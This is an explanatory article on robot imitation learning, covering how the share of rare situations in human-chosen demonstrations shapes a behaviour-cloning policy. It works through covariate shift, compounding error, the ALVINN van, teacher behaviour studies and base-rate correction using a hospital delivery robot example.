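# When the examples chosen to teach a robot do not match the situations it meets

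## How robots learn from examples that a person has chosen

Learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning, is a way of programming a robot by showing it a task instead of writing rules for it. A person performs the task, or steers the robot through it with a joystick, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions. Each recording is called a demonstration. A learning algorithm turns the demonstrations into a policy, a rule that maps what the robot observes to an action. Nobody can demonstrate every situation, so the person also has to choose which ones to record and how often to record each.

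A delivery robot carrying linen along a hospital corridor should roll down the middle at walking pace nearly all the time, but it must stop when someone steps out of a doorway. If a technician records a normal working day, the recordings will show hours of empty corridor and perhaps two or three people. A technician who worries about collisions will instead ask a colleague to step out of doorways all afternoon. The two sets of recordings can produce robots that behave differently, even if both show the right action at every moment.

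People still train robots this way. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of current robot learning, lists demonstrations gathered across many robots as one source of experience for learning physical behaviour, along with simulation and feedback from real runs. The robots it covers include arms that run on vision-language-action policies, which are large models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Selection matters at that scale too. The developers of one such policy, OpenVLA, heavily thinned out a large demonstration collection called DROID to improve performance, according to *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey, 2025).

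Some robots copy the actions in the demonstrations. Others use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from the demonstrations. This function scores behaviour by what the teacher seems to be aiming for, and the robot learns by trial and error to score well. In *Deep Generative Models in Robotics*, Urain, Mandlekar and colleagues (2024) judge reward inference to be more robust than copying but less stable to train, and say that copying has produced some of the most impressive results in practice.

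### What behaviour cloning averages

The plainest form of copying is behaviour cloning. It is ordinary supervised learning, the procedure that also trains image classifiers, with the observation as the input and the teacher's action as the correct answer. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets it out in a few steps. Cut all the demonstrations into single moments and call the number of moments M. Moment j consists of a situation sⱼ and the action aⱼ that the teacher took in it. The policy π has adjustable numbers θ (in a neural network, the connection weights). Training searches for the θ that makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

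L(θ) = (1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(aⱼ, π(sⱼ; θ))

The function ℓ measures the disagreement between the policy and the teacher at a single moment. For speeds and steering angles, it is usually the squared distance between their actions. For a choice among a few options, such as go or stop, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the teacher's choice.

The loss is therefore an average, and every recorded moment has the same weight in it. Parekh and colleagues bring out what follows by sorting the moments into k kinds of behaviour. If kind i supplies a fraction ρᵢ of the moments, and Lᵢ is the average loss within that kind, then

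L = ρ₁L₁ + ρ₂L₂ + … + ρₖLₖ

Each behaviour's share of the examples is its weight in the robot's training objective. If a teacher doubles one behaviour's share, errors in that behaviour count twice as much, and errors in some other behaviour count less, because the shares must add up to one.

The fractions are shares of recorded moments, not of demonstrations. Suppose the technician records 200 passes by a doorway, 150 with nobody there and 50 with a colleague stepping out. An empty pass lasts 4 seconds, and an encounter lasts 12 because the robot stops and waits. At ten records a second, each kind yields 6,000 moments, so encounters are a quarter of the demonstrations but make up half of the loss. If one pass in a hundred on the real ward brings an encounter, encounters fill only about 3 per cent of the time the robot spends passing doorways.

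### Three mixes of situations

The 50 per cent and 3 per cent figures belong to different probability distributions, and a third is distinct from both. The teaching distribution is the mix of situations in the demonstrations. The expert's distribution is the mix that a competent driver would meet while doing the real job. The deployment distribution is the mix that the robot meets when it drives by its own policy, and it can include situations that no competent driver gets into, such as a wheel scraping along the wall.

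This kind of mismatch is usually called covariate shift. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which inputs occur with different frequencies in training and in use, while the right output for each input stays the same. For example, the robot should stop when someone steps out, both in the recordings and on the ward, but people step out at different rates in the two. Writers on robot learning apply the term to two mismatches with different causes, though, and the shared name obscures the difference.

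One gap arises before training, when the teacher selects examples whose distribution differs from the expert's. This need not be deliberate. Seo and colleagues give the example of a sensor that records more often in one room than in another. They tested such a skew in Four Rooms, a small grid world in which a simulated agent walks through connected rooms to a goal. Room 3 supplied 8.9 per cent of the expert's original data. They resampled the data until Room 3 supplied 40 per cent, without changing the expert's action in any cell. The policy trained to copy the expert from this data picked the expert's move in 26 of the 27 cells of Room 3 but still made mistakes in the other rooms. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert 100, it averaged 88.5 over all its runs but only 55.3 over the worst quarter.

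The choice of model limits how far this result generalizes. Seo and colleagues deliberately used a simple model that could not match the expert in every cell, so improving its accuracy in one room could reduce its accuracy in another. A model that could match the expert in every cell would bring every term of the loss to zero, whatever the proportions.

The other gap is between the expert's distribution and the deployment distribution, and the policy's own mistakes cause it. A robot's action helps to determine what the robot sees next, as Laskey, Lee and Goldberg (2017) stress in *DART*, whereas a program that mislabels one photograph still gets the same next photograph. A slight steering error puts the delivery robot ten centimetres off centre, where there are fewer demonstrations. Its next action is therefore a little worse and takes it somewhere with even fewer, a process called compounding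 error.

Suppose a robot's policy makes a mistake once in a thousand steps as long as it stays in situations like those in its examples. If it recovers at once from each mistake, a run of 100 steps contains 0.1 mistakes on average, and a run of 200 steps contains 0.2. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the average rises to about 5 wrong steps in a run of 100 and about 19 in a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the error. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, a 2026 paper that applies the same analysis to agents built on language models, gives this quadratic growth as the worst case for behaviour cloning. Cloning can do better when the policy copies the driver almost perfectly, because it then stays in the situations the driver's examples cover. Laskey and colleagues found in simulation that with enough data and a flexible enough network, cloning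 did as well as a method that collects expert corrections during the robot's own runs.

Urain and colleagues list compounding error and the mismatch between demonstrations and real use as separate challenges, and a remedy for one can leave the other unsolved. If the technician records a full month of normal work, the teaching examples have the same distribution as the expert's work, but the robot still has no example of coming away from the wall, because a careful driver never went near it. If an expert instead reviews the robot's own runs and supplies the right action for every awkward position in them, the robot learns to steer back to the middle. But if those runs took place at night in an empty corridor, they contain no new encounters with people, and the robot may be as bad with people as it was before.

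Both problems still concern researchers. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls behaviour cloning simple and effective, but names covariate shift as a primary obstacle to trusting the resulting policies in the real world. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) offers another method for narrowing the gap between the states the expert visits and those the policy visits.

### ALVINN's drift off the road

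ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, was a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University, starting in the late 1980s. It turned a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels into a steering direction. Its builder, Dean Pomerleau, first trained it on computer-drawn roads. His paper *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that when the roads he chose for training curved less than the test road, the network performed poorly at a sharp bend.

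Pomerleau then had the network, ALVINN, learn from a person at the wheel, which took about five minutes. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes two dangers in this method. People drive down the centre of the road, so the network gets no examples of returning from the edge. And if training ends on a long straight stretch, the many near-identical images can erase what the network had learned about curves. The first danger made ALVINN a standard illustration of compounding error. According to Laskey and colleagues, the vehicle would start to drift towards the side of the road and could not recover, because nobody had collected any data there.

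To teach the network to steer back after an error, Pomerleau shifted and rotated each camera image in software. This made 14 more views in which the van seemed to be somewhere else on the road, and a simple geometric model supplied the steering that would bring it back in each one. He had considered swerving on purpose during training but rejected the idea because swerving in traffic is dangerous. The network would also have learned to copy the swerve off the road along with the return, unless someone switched the learning off during each swerve.

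In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau trained three networks on a 150-metre stretch of bicycle path that ended in a long right turn, then had each drive a different 100 metres at 4 miles per hour. The network trained only on the raw images soon ran off the right side of the path. Pomerleau attributed this to the turn at the end of training, which had biased the network towards the right. The failure is therefore a less pure case of compounding error than the usual retelling suggests, because the skewed proportions of the training examples pushed the van to one side and the network had no examples of coming back from there.

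The second network, trained with the shifted images, stayed on the path for the whole test but drove an average of 28.9 centimetres to the right of centre, with a standard deviation of 62.7 centimetres. For the third network, Pomerleau added a buffer of 200 training images so that images from the latest turn could not displace all the earlier ones. The average offset fell to 2.7 centimetres and the standard deviation to 14.8. All three networks saw the same number of images and differed only in the mix.

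The shifted images gave the network examples of recovery that kept the van on the path, but much of the bias from the last turn remained until the buffer also changed the proportions of the examples. The test did not include a network with the buffer but without the shifted images, so it does not show what effect the buffer has by itself. Pomerleau chose which images to discard from the buffer so that the average steering direction stayed close to straight ahead. This assumed that the van would make left and right turns equally often in the long run when deployed.

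### How often a situation occurs and how much it matters

That assumption concerned frequency, so it could not have helped with another weakness that Pomerleau (1992) described in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*. A typical training drive lasted four minutes and included few passing cars, if any, and a passing car during a test could make the steering erratic. Matching the frequencies of the real road would not have fixed this, because passing cars were rare there too. They needed more attention in training than they would get in proportion to their frequency.

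Suppose the hospital robot has an encounter on one in every hundred passes through a doorway, and that one failure to stop does as much harm as a thousand needless stops. If the policy makes mistakes at the same rate in passes with and without encounters, encounters make up 1 per cent of the passes but about 91 per cent of the expected harm. A rare case, meaning an uncommon situation that calls for different behaviour from the common ones, may be important or trivial, depending on what follows from a mistake.

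The behaviour cloning loss has no term for harm, so a given error in speed adds the same amount to the average whether the doorway is empty or a patient is standing in it. Parekh and colleagues find it reasonable that a robot should be best at what it does most, but they point out that safety may depend on the behaviours with few examples. A teacher who controls only the choice of demonstrations can give those behaviours more weight only by recording more examples of them.

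When a person chooses examples because they are important, the training data makes those situations look more common than they are. If half the recorded moments show someone stepping out, the corridor may be very busy, or a worried technician may have chosen many such moments. Training treats the two cases alike. This partly helps the worried technician, because errors in front of people now count heavily in the loss. But it is a disadvantage when the camera image is ambiguous, such as when a door is half open with a shadow behind it. If stopping was the right action in half of the recorded moments that looked like this, the policy will tend to stop, although on the real ward there is almost never anyone behind the door.

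## Choosing the situations to demonstrate

A technician who has a colleague step out of doorways all afternoon is knowingly showing the robot more of these encounters than it will meet on the ward. Other gaps between the teaching distribution and the deployment distribution are unintended. The technician may start every run from the same convenient spot, skip a situation because staging it would take a hospital bed and two porters, or stop recording because the robot seems to have learned the task. Researchers have studied several of these causes separately, often with a few dozen volunteers and a robot arm on a table.

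### Examples that inform

People who teach by example rarely pick their examples at random. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, had 39 online workers write examples that would teach a friend four rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits". The workers marked each string as fitting or breaking the rule. They gave roughly equal numbers of each, although hardly any random string consists of five digits. Many of the rule-breaking strings were near misses, such as 1234A, which is one character away from 12345.

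A technician with the same habit would pair recordings of someone stepping out of a doorway with about as many of someone standing still in it. Such pairs help the robot learn when to stop and when to drive on. They also fill the recordings with borderline situations, which will take up very little of the robot's working day.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, turned this habit into a mathematical model of demonstration. It starts with a person who is only doing the task. In state s, this person takes action a with probability

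Doing(a | s, R) = exp(Q\*(s, a)/λ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q\*(s, a′)/λ)

Here R is the reward function, and Q\*(s, a) is the most total reward the person can expect after taking action a. The number λ sets how often the person makes a poor choice; near zero, the best action almost always wins. Multiplying these probabilities along a path j gives Doing(j | R), the probability of the whole path. An observer who sees the path but does not know R can then work backwards with Bayes' rule:

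Observing(R | j) = Doing(j | R) P(R) / Σ_R′ Doing(j | R′) P(R′)

P(R) is the observer's belief before seeing anything, and Ho and colleagues take every reward function to be equally likely at that stage. A person who is showing the task picks a path for its effect on this observer:

Showing(j | R) = Observing(R | j)^α / Σⱼ′ Observing(R | j′)^α

At α = 0 the teacher picks a path at random. As α grows, the teacher settles on the path that best reveals the goal.

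Suppose a porter steers the linen robot to a storeroom, and an observer does not know whether the linen belongs there or in the laundry next door. A north passage and a south passage both lead to the two rooms. People heading for the storeroom use each passage half the time, but people heading for the laundry take the north one on four trips out of five. If the robot goes north, the probability that it is heading for the storeroom is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8), or 38 per cent. If it goes south, the probability is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 71 per cent. A porter on an ordinary shift would go south on half the trips, but the same porter showing the route would therefore go south 65 per cent of the time with α = 1 and about 96 per cent with α = 5.

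Ho and colleagues compared the model with people's behavior. In one experiment, 59 people moved through a small on-screen grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal. Others earned a bonus based on how well a partner, who didn't know where the goal was, did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, one route showed the goal more clearly than the other. People moving for a partner took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach the goal. They also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

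In the other experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of white and coloured tiles. White tiles were always safe, and each of three colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, which participants knew in advance. Those only doing the task went efficiently to the goal, while those showing it to a partner wandered across the safe colours and looped between them, returning to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those only doing the task. They lost no points by taking these detours. A porter on a shift would lose time by looping, so demonstrations from a real ward would probably contain less of it.

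The effect on the robot depends on how it learns. When Ho and colleagues fed both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, it recovered the tile values better from the people who were showing, even though it was not told they were teaching. A loop across orange tiles is good evidence that orange is safe, but a robot trained by behaviour cloning would not infer this and would just learn to loop on orange tiles.

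### Staging costs and handy starting points

On the ward, one doorway pass in a hundred involves an encounter, so recording 50 natural encounters takes about 5,000 passes. A colleague can stage 50 in an afternoon, which raises their share of the recordings. An emergency team running past with a patient is also rare, but no team is available to stage it, so it is never recorded. In both cases, the situation's share of the recordings has little to do with its importance. Danger can also keep a situation out of the recordings, as it did with Pomerleau's swerves.

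Habit also shapes which situations people demonstrate. Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, watched untrained people teach a robot a movement. Early on, they often demonstrated large actions aimed straight at the target. Later, most of them varied the direction but not the size, so their demonstrations left out much of what the robot needed to see. People also differ in how they choose examples. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes a 2011 experiment in which people taught a robot which objects it could grasp with one hand, using as few examples as possible. They followed three strategies, one of which was to start with easy cases and work up to harder ones.

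In *EgoGuide*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) measured how much a robot's performance suffers when its demonstrations repeat one another. People recorded the demonstrations without a robot, using a hand-held gripper with a camera. Before each recording, a headset displayed scores for how much the current view and hand position differed from those already in the dataset. For each task, users collected one dataset with these scores and one of the same size without them. When the task was to pick up a cube and put it in a box, the scores made little difference with 100 demonstrations. The robot succeeded in 30 per cent of trials with them and 25 per cent without. With 300 demonstrations, it succeeded in 95 per cent with the scores and 50 per cent without. Each percentage is based on 20 trials, so the larger gap is 19 successes against 10.

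The scores led people towards unusual positions, so the guided dataset probably had a less natural mix than the unguided one. Training on it still gave better results in tests that placed the objects at random. So for start positions, covering the whole area can help more than matching how often each position occurs in everyday use, at least when there are few demonstrations.

In *Benchmark for Skill Learning from Demonstration*, Rana, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained four learning methods on demonstrations from nine people and ran the learned skills 720 times on a real robot arm. Ratings generally fell when the arm started further from the target than it had in the demonstrations. Because the experimenters set the demonstrated start positions themselves, the study measures how a narrow set of demonstrations affects performance, not how people come to choose one.

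### What the interface leaves out

Sometimes a teacher picks the right situation but the equipment fails to record it. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a study from a team with more than 200,000 hours of robot data, operators had to choose which of a robot's two arms to use. They could see the target object even when it was outside the robot's camera view, so the recordings did not always show what they had based their choice on. A policy trained on these recordings picked the correct arm half the time, which is no better than chance. When the operators made searching for the object part of the demonstration, the policy picked correctly every time.

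The interface also changes how long each situation takes to record, and therefore how much weight it has in the loss. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach the same tasks by guiding the arm by hand, with a joystick and with hand gestures. Picking up a peg took an average of 17 seconds with hand guidance and 26 with the joystick. Wrapping a cable took 24 seconds with hand guidance and 65 with the joystick. If a teacher records equal numbers of both tasks, cable wrapping fills about 58 per cent of the recorded moments with hand guidance and about 70 per cent with the joystick, without anyone deciding to give it more weight.

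Guiding the robot by hand produces more consistent actions but a narrower range of states than some other methods. *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) compared it with a virtual-reality controller and a spacemouse, a one-handed device similar to a joystick, and found this difference with both. One person demonstrated each task 100 times with each device. Combining a few hand-guided demonstrations with a larger number from virtual reality gave results 20 per cent better on average than any single device.

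The interface that helps people produce the most successful demonstrations may not produce the best ones for training a robot. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) reports a test with a many-fingered robot hand. Novices succeeded in 441 of 600 trials when the display emphasised only the thumb and index finger, and in 320 when it showed the hand's real shape. Demonstrations from the simplified display gave the best results of any novice group when used to train one kind of policy, but the worst when used to train another.

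### What the teacher does not know about the robot

Most teachers have to guess which situations a robot has mastered and which they still need to demonstrate. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. They conclude that demonstrations are less diverse when the robot learns only after the teaching has ended, largely because teachers cannot see what their examples have changed. They describe the work as preliminary.

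Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, put numbers on the problem. Let B be the set of cases the robot should handle, R the set it can handle after training, and b the set of demonstrations. With vertical bars for the size of a set, their two measures are

efficacy ε = |R ∩ B| / |B|

efficiency η = ε / |b|

Efficacy is the fraction of the job that the robot has learned, and efficiency is that fraction divided by the number of demonstrations. Two other measures are counts of failures. An undemonstrated state is a case the teacher never showed and the robot still cannot handle. An ambiguous demonstration adds little or nothing, usually because it closely resembles an earlier one.

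In the first experiment, 30 people with no robotics background guided a light robot arm through a flat maze with 140 possible starting points. Without feedback, the median efficiency was 7.6 per cent. It rose to 13.4 per cent when, after each demonstration, people saw a picture of the starting points from which the robot would now succeed. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next made hardly any further difference. Without the picture, people tended to stop too soon.

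The next experiment took place at a plant nursery. Sena and Howard asked 36 workers, in four groups of nine, to teach a robot arm to remove plants from a tray of 100. Each worker taught three sessions of up to 15 minutes.

| What the teacher saw during the session | Mean efficiency | Undemonstrated states | Ambiguous demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 499 | 54 |
| The robot repeating the last demonstration | 13.9% | 619 | 51 |
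| The robot trying the four corners and the centre | 23.5% | 827 | 6 |
| The robot trying plants of the teacher's choice | 15.3% | 485 | 39 |

Teachers who watched the robot try the corners and the centre wasted almost no demonstrations. But this group also left the most plants that the robot could not pick. If the totals cover all 27 sessions in each group, they left about 31 plants per session, against 18 for the teachers who saw no test runs. Sena and Howard suggest that the teachers stopped too early or ran out of time. The five test runs after each demonstration took about two minutes.

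The efficiency score obscures this because it is divided by the number of demonstrations, which favours stopping early. Three demonstrations that let the robot pick 70 of the 100 plants score 23 per cent, while eight that let it pick all 100 score 12.5 per cent. The score also counts every case equally, which suits a tray where each plant needs picking once, but a corridor robot with a high score could still be unable to handle the one case in which somebody gets hurt.

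People who chose their own test plants did little better than those who saw nothing. Someone who doesn't think of a situation when demonstrating is unlikely to think of it when testing. Spreading the demonstrations evenly doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Mulligan* (2026) points out that when a policy's failures cluster in a few starting states, an operator who spreads demonstrations evenly spends most of their time on states the policy already handles.

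### Training the teacher

A robot can show its teacher gaps in the examples by requesting particular demonstrations. The algorithms for this are covered later, in the discussion of the robot's own runs. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, Hou, Eiben and colleagues (2025) studied whether people choose better demonstrations on their own after a round of such requests.

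The 26 participants used a joystick to make a simulated arm push a cube around an obstacle. Each person gave ten demonstrations from start positions they chose, then ten from positions the robot requested, then ten more from positions they chose. Finally, they chose ten start positions for a harder version with an extra obstacle. For 13 people, the robot's requests began close to the goal and moved gradually further away. The other 13 worked with EARLY, an older method that requests the start positions where the robot's predictions are least certain.

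With the demonstrations that people chose after the requests, the median success rate was 90 per cent in the easy-to-hard group and 0 in the EARLY group. On the harder version, it was 45 per cent and 0. These gaps overstate what the people had learned, because each group's demonstrations were used with that group's own learning method, and the easy-to-hard method was far stronger. Given an expert's demonstrations of the original task, it reached 100 per cent, while EARLY reached about 40.

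The change in each person's own results is a fairer measure. The median gain was 15 percentage points in the easy-to-hard group and zero in the EARLY group, comparing the demonstrations people chose before the requests with those they chose afterwards. There was no group without requests, so some of the 15 points may come from practice with the joystick. Seven of the 13 people in the easy-to-hard group said they had switched to an easy-to-hard order themselves. Only one person in the EARLY group worked out what the requests had in common.

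Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, trained people in how to move during a demonstration, not in which situations to demonstrate. They began with scripted demonstrations in simulation, all of which completed the task. Policies trained on demonstrations with a consistent path, grip angle and timing grasped the object in 87.5 per cent of trials. When any one of the three varied, success fell to 10 per cent or less. A teacher should therefore vary the situations but handle each one in much the same way.

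They then recruited 20 novices, ten per group. Both groups practised with 90 demonstrations, but only one group had a headset that displayed the recommended path, grip and speed. After practice the cues disappeared, and everyone recorded new demonstrations, 30 per task. Success rates for robots trained on them were:

| Task | Trained with cues | Practice only |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a prism, before practice | 14% | 17% |
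| Lifting a prism, after practice | 75% | 15% |
| Lifting a cube, after practice | 91% | 25% |
| Putting two objects in a bowl in order | 55% | 0% |
| Avoiding an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Lifting five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

Every person who trained with the cues improved more on the prism than every person who did not, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference, even with groups of ten. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), an earlier experiment by the same three researchers, also found that guidance helped. After guidance, novices who gave only eight demonstrations improved the robot's learning by 89 per cent on the skill they had practised and by 70 per cent on new ones.

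It is harder to say how far these results generalize. Hou and colleagues recruited participants through posters on a university campus. All 26 were under 40, and 18 had some experience of machine learning. Sun and colleagues used one robot arm, one learning method and stationary objects. The bigger problem here is that neither study included a rare case. The start positions differed in difficulty, but they all called for the same kind of movement. The studies therefore cannot show how teachers choose what to demonstrate when one situation is a hundred times rarer than another and far more dangerous, or whether training would improve that choice.

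### Comparing the shares

Until someone runs that experiment, a teacher can at least document the choice by listing the types of situation, estimating each type's frequency in use, recording its share of the demonstrations, and explaining every large gap between frequency and share.

The list should separate two situations if they call for different actions or if the robot could mistake one for the other. It helps to ask someone who works on the ward, since a nurse will think of parked beds that a robotics technician may overlook. Logs from a robot already in service can show how often each situation occurs. If there is no such robot, someone can follow the porter for a week with a tally sheet, though this will miss trouble caused by the robot's own actions.

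Suppose the tally for the corridor robot covers 2,000 doorway passes. An ordinary pass takes 4 seconds, an encounter takes 12, and squeezing past a parked bed takes 10. The demonstrations are the same 200 recordings by the technician, now sorted into finer categories.

| Situation at the doorway | Passes in the tally | Share of time in use | Demonstrations | Share of recorded moments | Reason for the gap |
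|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door closed, nobody there | 1,860 | 89.9% | 148 | 49.3% | Encounters take up half the data |
| Door half open, nobody there | 100 | 4.8% | 2 | 0.7% | Technician shut the doors first |
| Someone steps out | 20 | 2.9% | 50 | 50.0% | Deliberate, because of the harm |
| Parked bed narrows the way | 20 | 2.4% | 0 | 0% | No spare bed that afternoon |
| Emergency team runs past | 0 | Unknown | 0 | 0% | Nobody could stage it |
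| Robot scrapes along the wall | 0 | Unknown | 0 | 0% | The porter never does this |

The technician chose to make encounters half of the data and can defend that choice, though half may not be the right share. The gaps for half-open doors and parked beds are accidental, and another afternoon of demonstrations with a borrowed bed would close them.

If the colleague opened the door a little before each staged encounter, the recordings contain 52 half-open doors, and someone steps out of 50 of them, or 96 per cent. On the ward, even if every encounter begins that way, someone steps out of only 20 in 120 half-open doors, or 17 per cent. A policy trained on these recordings is therefore likely to learn to stop at half-open doors. The technician would miss this by counting only what happened at each doorway and not what the robot saw beforehand. Adding 50 recordings of half-open doors with nobody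 behind them would lower the share in the recordings from 96 to 49 per cent.

Small counts in the tally need caution. If passes are independent, 20 encounters in 2,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6 to 1.5 per cent. Encounters cluster during visiting hours, which widens the range. A count of zero is even weaker evidence, because an emergency team could run past once in every 670 passes and still have about a 5 per cent chance of being missed by the tally. The row for emergency teams should stay in the table, marked "unknown", so that whoever tests the robot knows that nobody has shown the robot what to do in that situation.

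## Working out how the share of rare cases changes behaviour

A situation can take up far more of the recordings than of the working day without changing what the robot does. To see when the gap matters, group the recorded moments by what the robot observed. Let q(o) be the fraction of moments with observation o, and q(a | o) the fraction of those moments in which the teacher took action a. The behaviour cloning loss is then

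L(π) = Σₒ q(o) Σₐ q(a | o) ℓ(a, π(o))

If the policy is flexible enough to choose its response to each observation separately, training can minimise each inner sum separately. Multiplying an inner sum by 0.5 instead of 0.03 changes its contribution to the total but not the response that minimises it, which depends only on q(a | o). If the camera plainly shows a person in the doorway and the teacher always stops there, q(stop | o) is 1 whether such moments fill half the recordings or 3 per cent of them. If the share is zero, however, the loss has no term for that observation, and the robot's response to it results from what it learned from other observations.

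So the shares do not change the solution if the observation determines the right action, the policy can represent the right action for every observation at once, and there are plenty of recordings of each. Statisticians have proved a version of this. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied ordinary training on the examples as they come, with no adjustment for deployment. For a broad class of models that can represent the true relation between input and output, they showed that no other method has a better worst-case error, apart from a constant factor. The error shrinks in proportion to

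Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of training examples. I_S and I_T are matrices that measure how much a typical example tells the learner about the model's parameters, in training and in deployment respectively. The mix of situations therefore still affects how many examples the learner needs, though not the answer it eventually reaches. The guarantee fails when the model cannot represent the true relation, and weighting the examples by their frequency in deployment can then do better.

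Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reach a similar conclusion for robots. With unlimited data, behaviour cloning recovers the expert's policy if the robot can represent that policy. They found that the simulated benchmarks then in common use all fell into this easy case, and that plain cloning did very well on them. Such benchmarks are therefore unlikely to reveal harm from skewed proportions.

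### When the robot cannot tell the cases apart

A camera in the corridor cannot see through a closed door. Suppose the robot's only clue is a shadow under the door, which appears in 80 per cent of the passes where someone is about to step out and in 10 per cent of the others. Someone steps out in 1 per cent of passes on the ward but in 50 per cent of the demonstrations. For simplicity, the robot decides once per pass, just before the doorway, whether to stop or drive on. The technician arranged the encounters, so in the recordings the robot stops whenever someone is about to step out and at no other time.

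Bayes' rule gives the chance that someone is coming when there is a shadow:

On the ward: (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 7.5%

In the recordings: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 89%

Without a shadow, the chance is 0.2 per cent on the ward and 18 per cent in the recordings. The right action in each situation is the same in both places, but the robot responds to shadows, and the proportion of shadows that require a stop differs between the two. In terms of what the robot observes, this is not covariate shift, so the guarantee from Ge and colleagues does not apply. More recordings in the same proportions would only teach the robot the 89 per cent figure more precisely.

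A policy that reproduces the demonstrated frequencies chooses at random between stopping and driving on. It stops at 89 per cent of doors with a shadow and 18 per cent of doors without one. When nobody is coming, it stops needlessly in 0.1 × 0.89 + 0.9 × 0.18, or about 25 per cent of passes. If the technician had recorded the ward's natural mix, the figure would be about 1 per cent.

The natural mix is worse for anyone behind the door, because the robot trained on it stops in only 6 per cent of encounters, compared with 75 per cent for the robot trained on the half-and-half mix.

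If a policy outputs a speed and is trained with squared error as the loss, its best response is the average of the demonstrated speeds. After half-and-half training, the robot would pass a shadow at 11 per cent of walking pace and all other doors at 82 per cent, although the technician never demonstrated either speed.

### Correcting the odds

Someone who knows both base rates can undo the distortion. Given a shadow, the odds in the recordings are 8 to 1 that someone is coming. Before anyone looks for a shadow, the odds are 1 to 1 in the recordings and 1 to 99 on the ward. Dividing 8 by 99 gives odds of 0.081 to 1, which is the 7.5 per cent found above. In general, if the rare case has share t in training and d in deployment,

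deployment odds = training odds × [d / (1 − d)] / [t / (1 − t)]

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved an equivalent formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the version for any number of cases, which multiplies each case's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to one. The correction needs no retraining, so it can change with the time of day. If someone steps out on 5 per cent of passes during visiting hours and on 0.1 per cent at night, a shadow that means a 30 per cent chance of a person during visiting hours means a 0.8 per cent chance at night.

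Medical data offer a good check on the formula. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) trained models on records from 2,695 women with tumours in or near the ovaries, 19 per cent of which were malignant. They then used several methods to balance the data so that half the tumours were malignant, and trained the models again. By the odds formula, the balanced models should overstate the odds of cancer by a factor of about 4.2. The errors the researchers measured on other patients correspond to factors between 3.7 and 4.5.

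The models ranked patients by risk about equally well with and without balancing. When a predicted probability of 50 per cent counted as a positive result, balancing raised the share of malignant tumours detected from about 30 per cent to about 70, but also caused more false alarms. Lowering the cut-off to 19 per cent without balancing had much the same effect. The survey *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes a later study of 1,566 health prediction models, which also found that models overestimated risks after balancing, generally without ranking patients any better.

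The correction assumes that each case looks the same in training as in deployment, so that only the frequencies differ. A technician can easily break this assumption. If the colleague always stands close to the door before a staged encounter, the shadow may appear in all the staged encounters instead of 80 per cent of them, and dividing by 99 gives the wrong answer. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) found the same problem with SMOTE, a method that creates artificial rare examples by interpolating between real ones. The artificial examples had changed what the rare case looked like, so the base-rate formula did not correct the resulting probabilities, but refitting them to separate, real data did.

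Before anyone corrects the policy's outputs, they must also match the frequencies in its training data. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) states this condition explicitly for image classifiers. Many robot policies do not meet it. Diffusion policies, for example, start from random numbers and remove the noise step by step until a sequence of movements remains. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* that these policies often do not reproduce the variety in the demonstrations, although their designers expected them to. In one task, a robot had to push a T-shaped block through half a turn, and clockwise and anticlockwise worked equally well. Every batch of training data contained equal numbers of clockwise and anticlockwise examples. Across ten trained policies, an average of 97.6 per cent of runs still went in the policy's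 preferred direction, which differed from one policy to the next.

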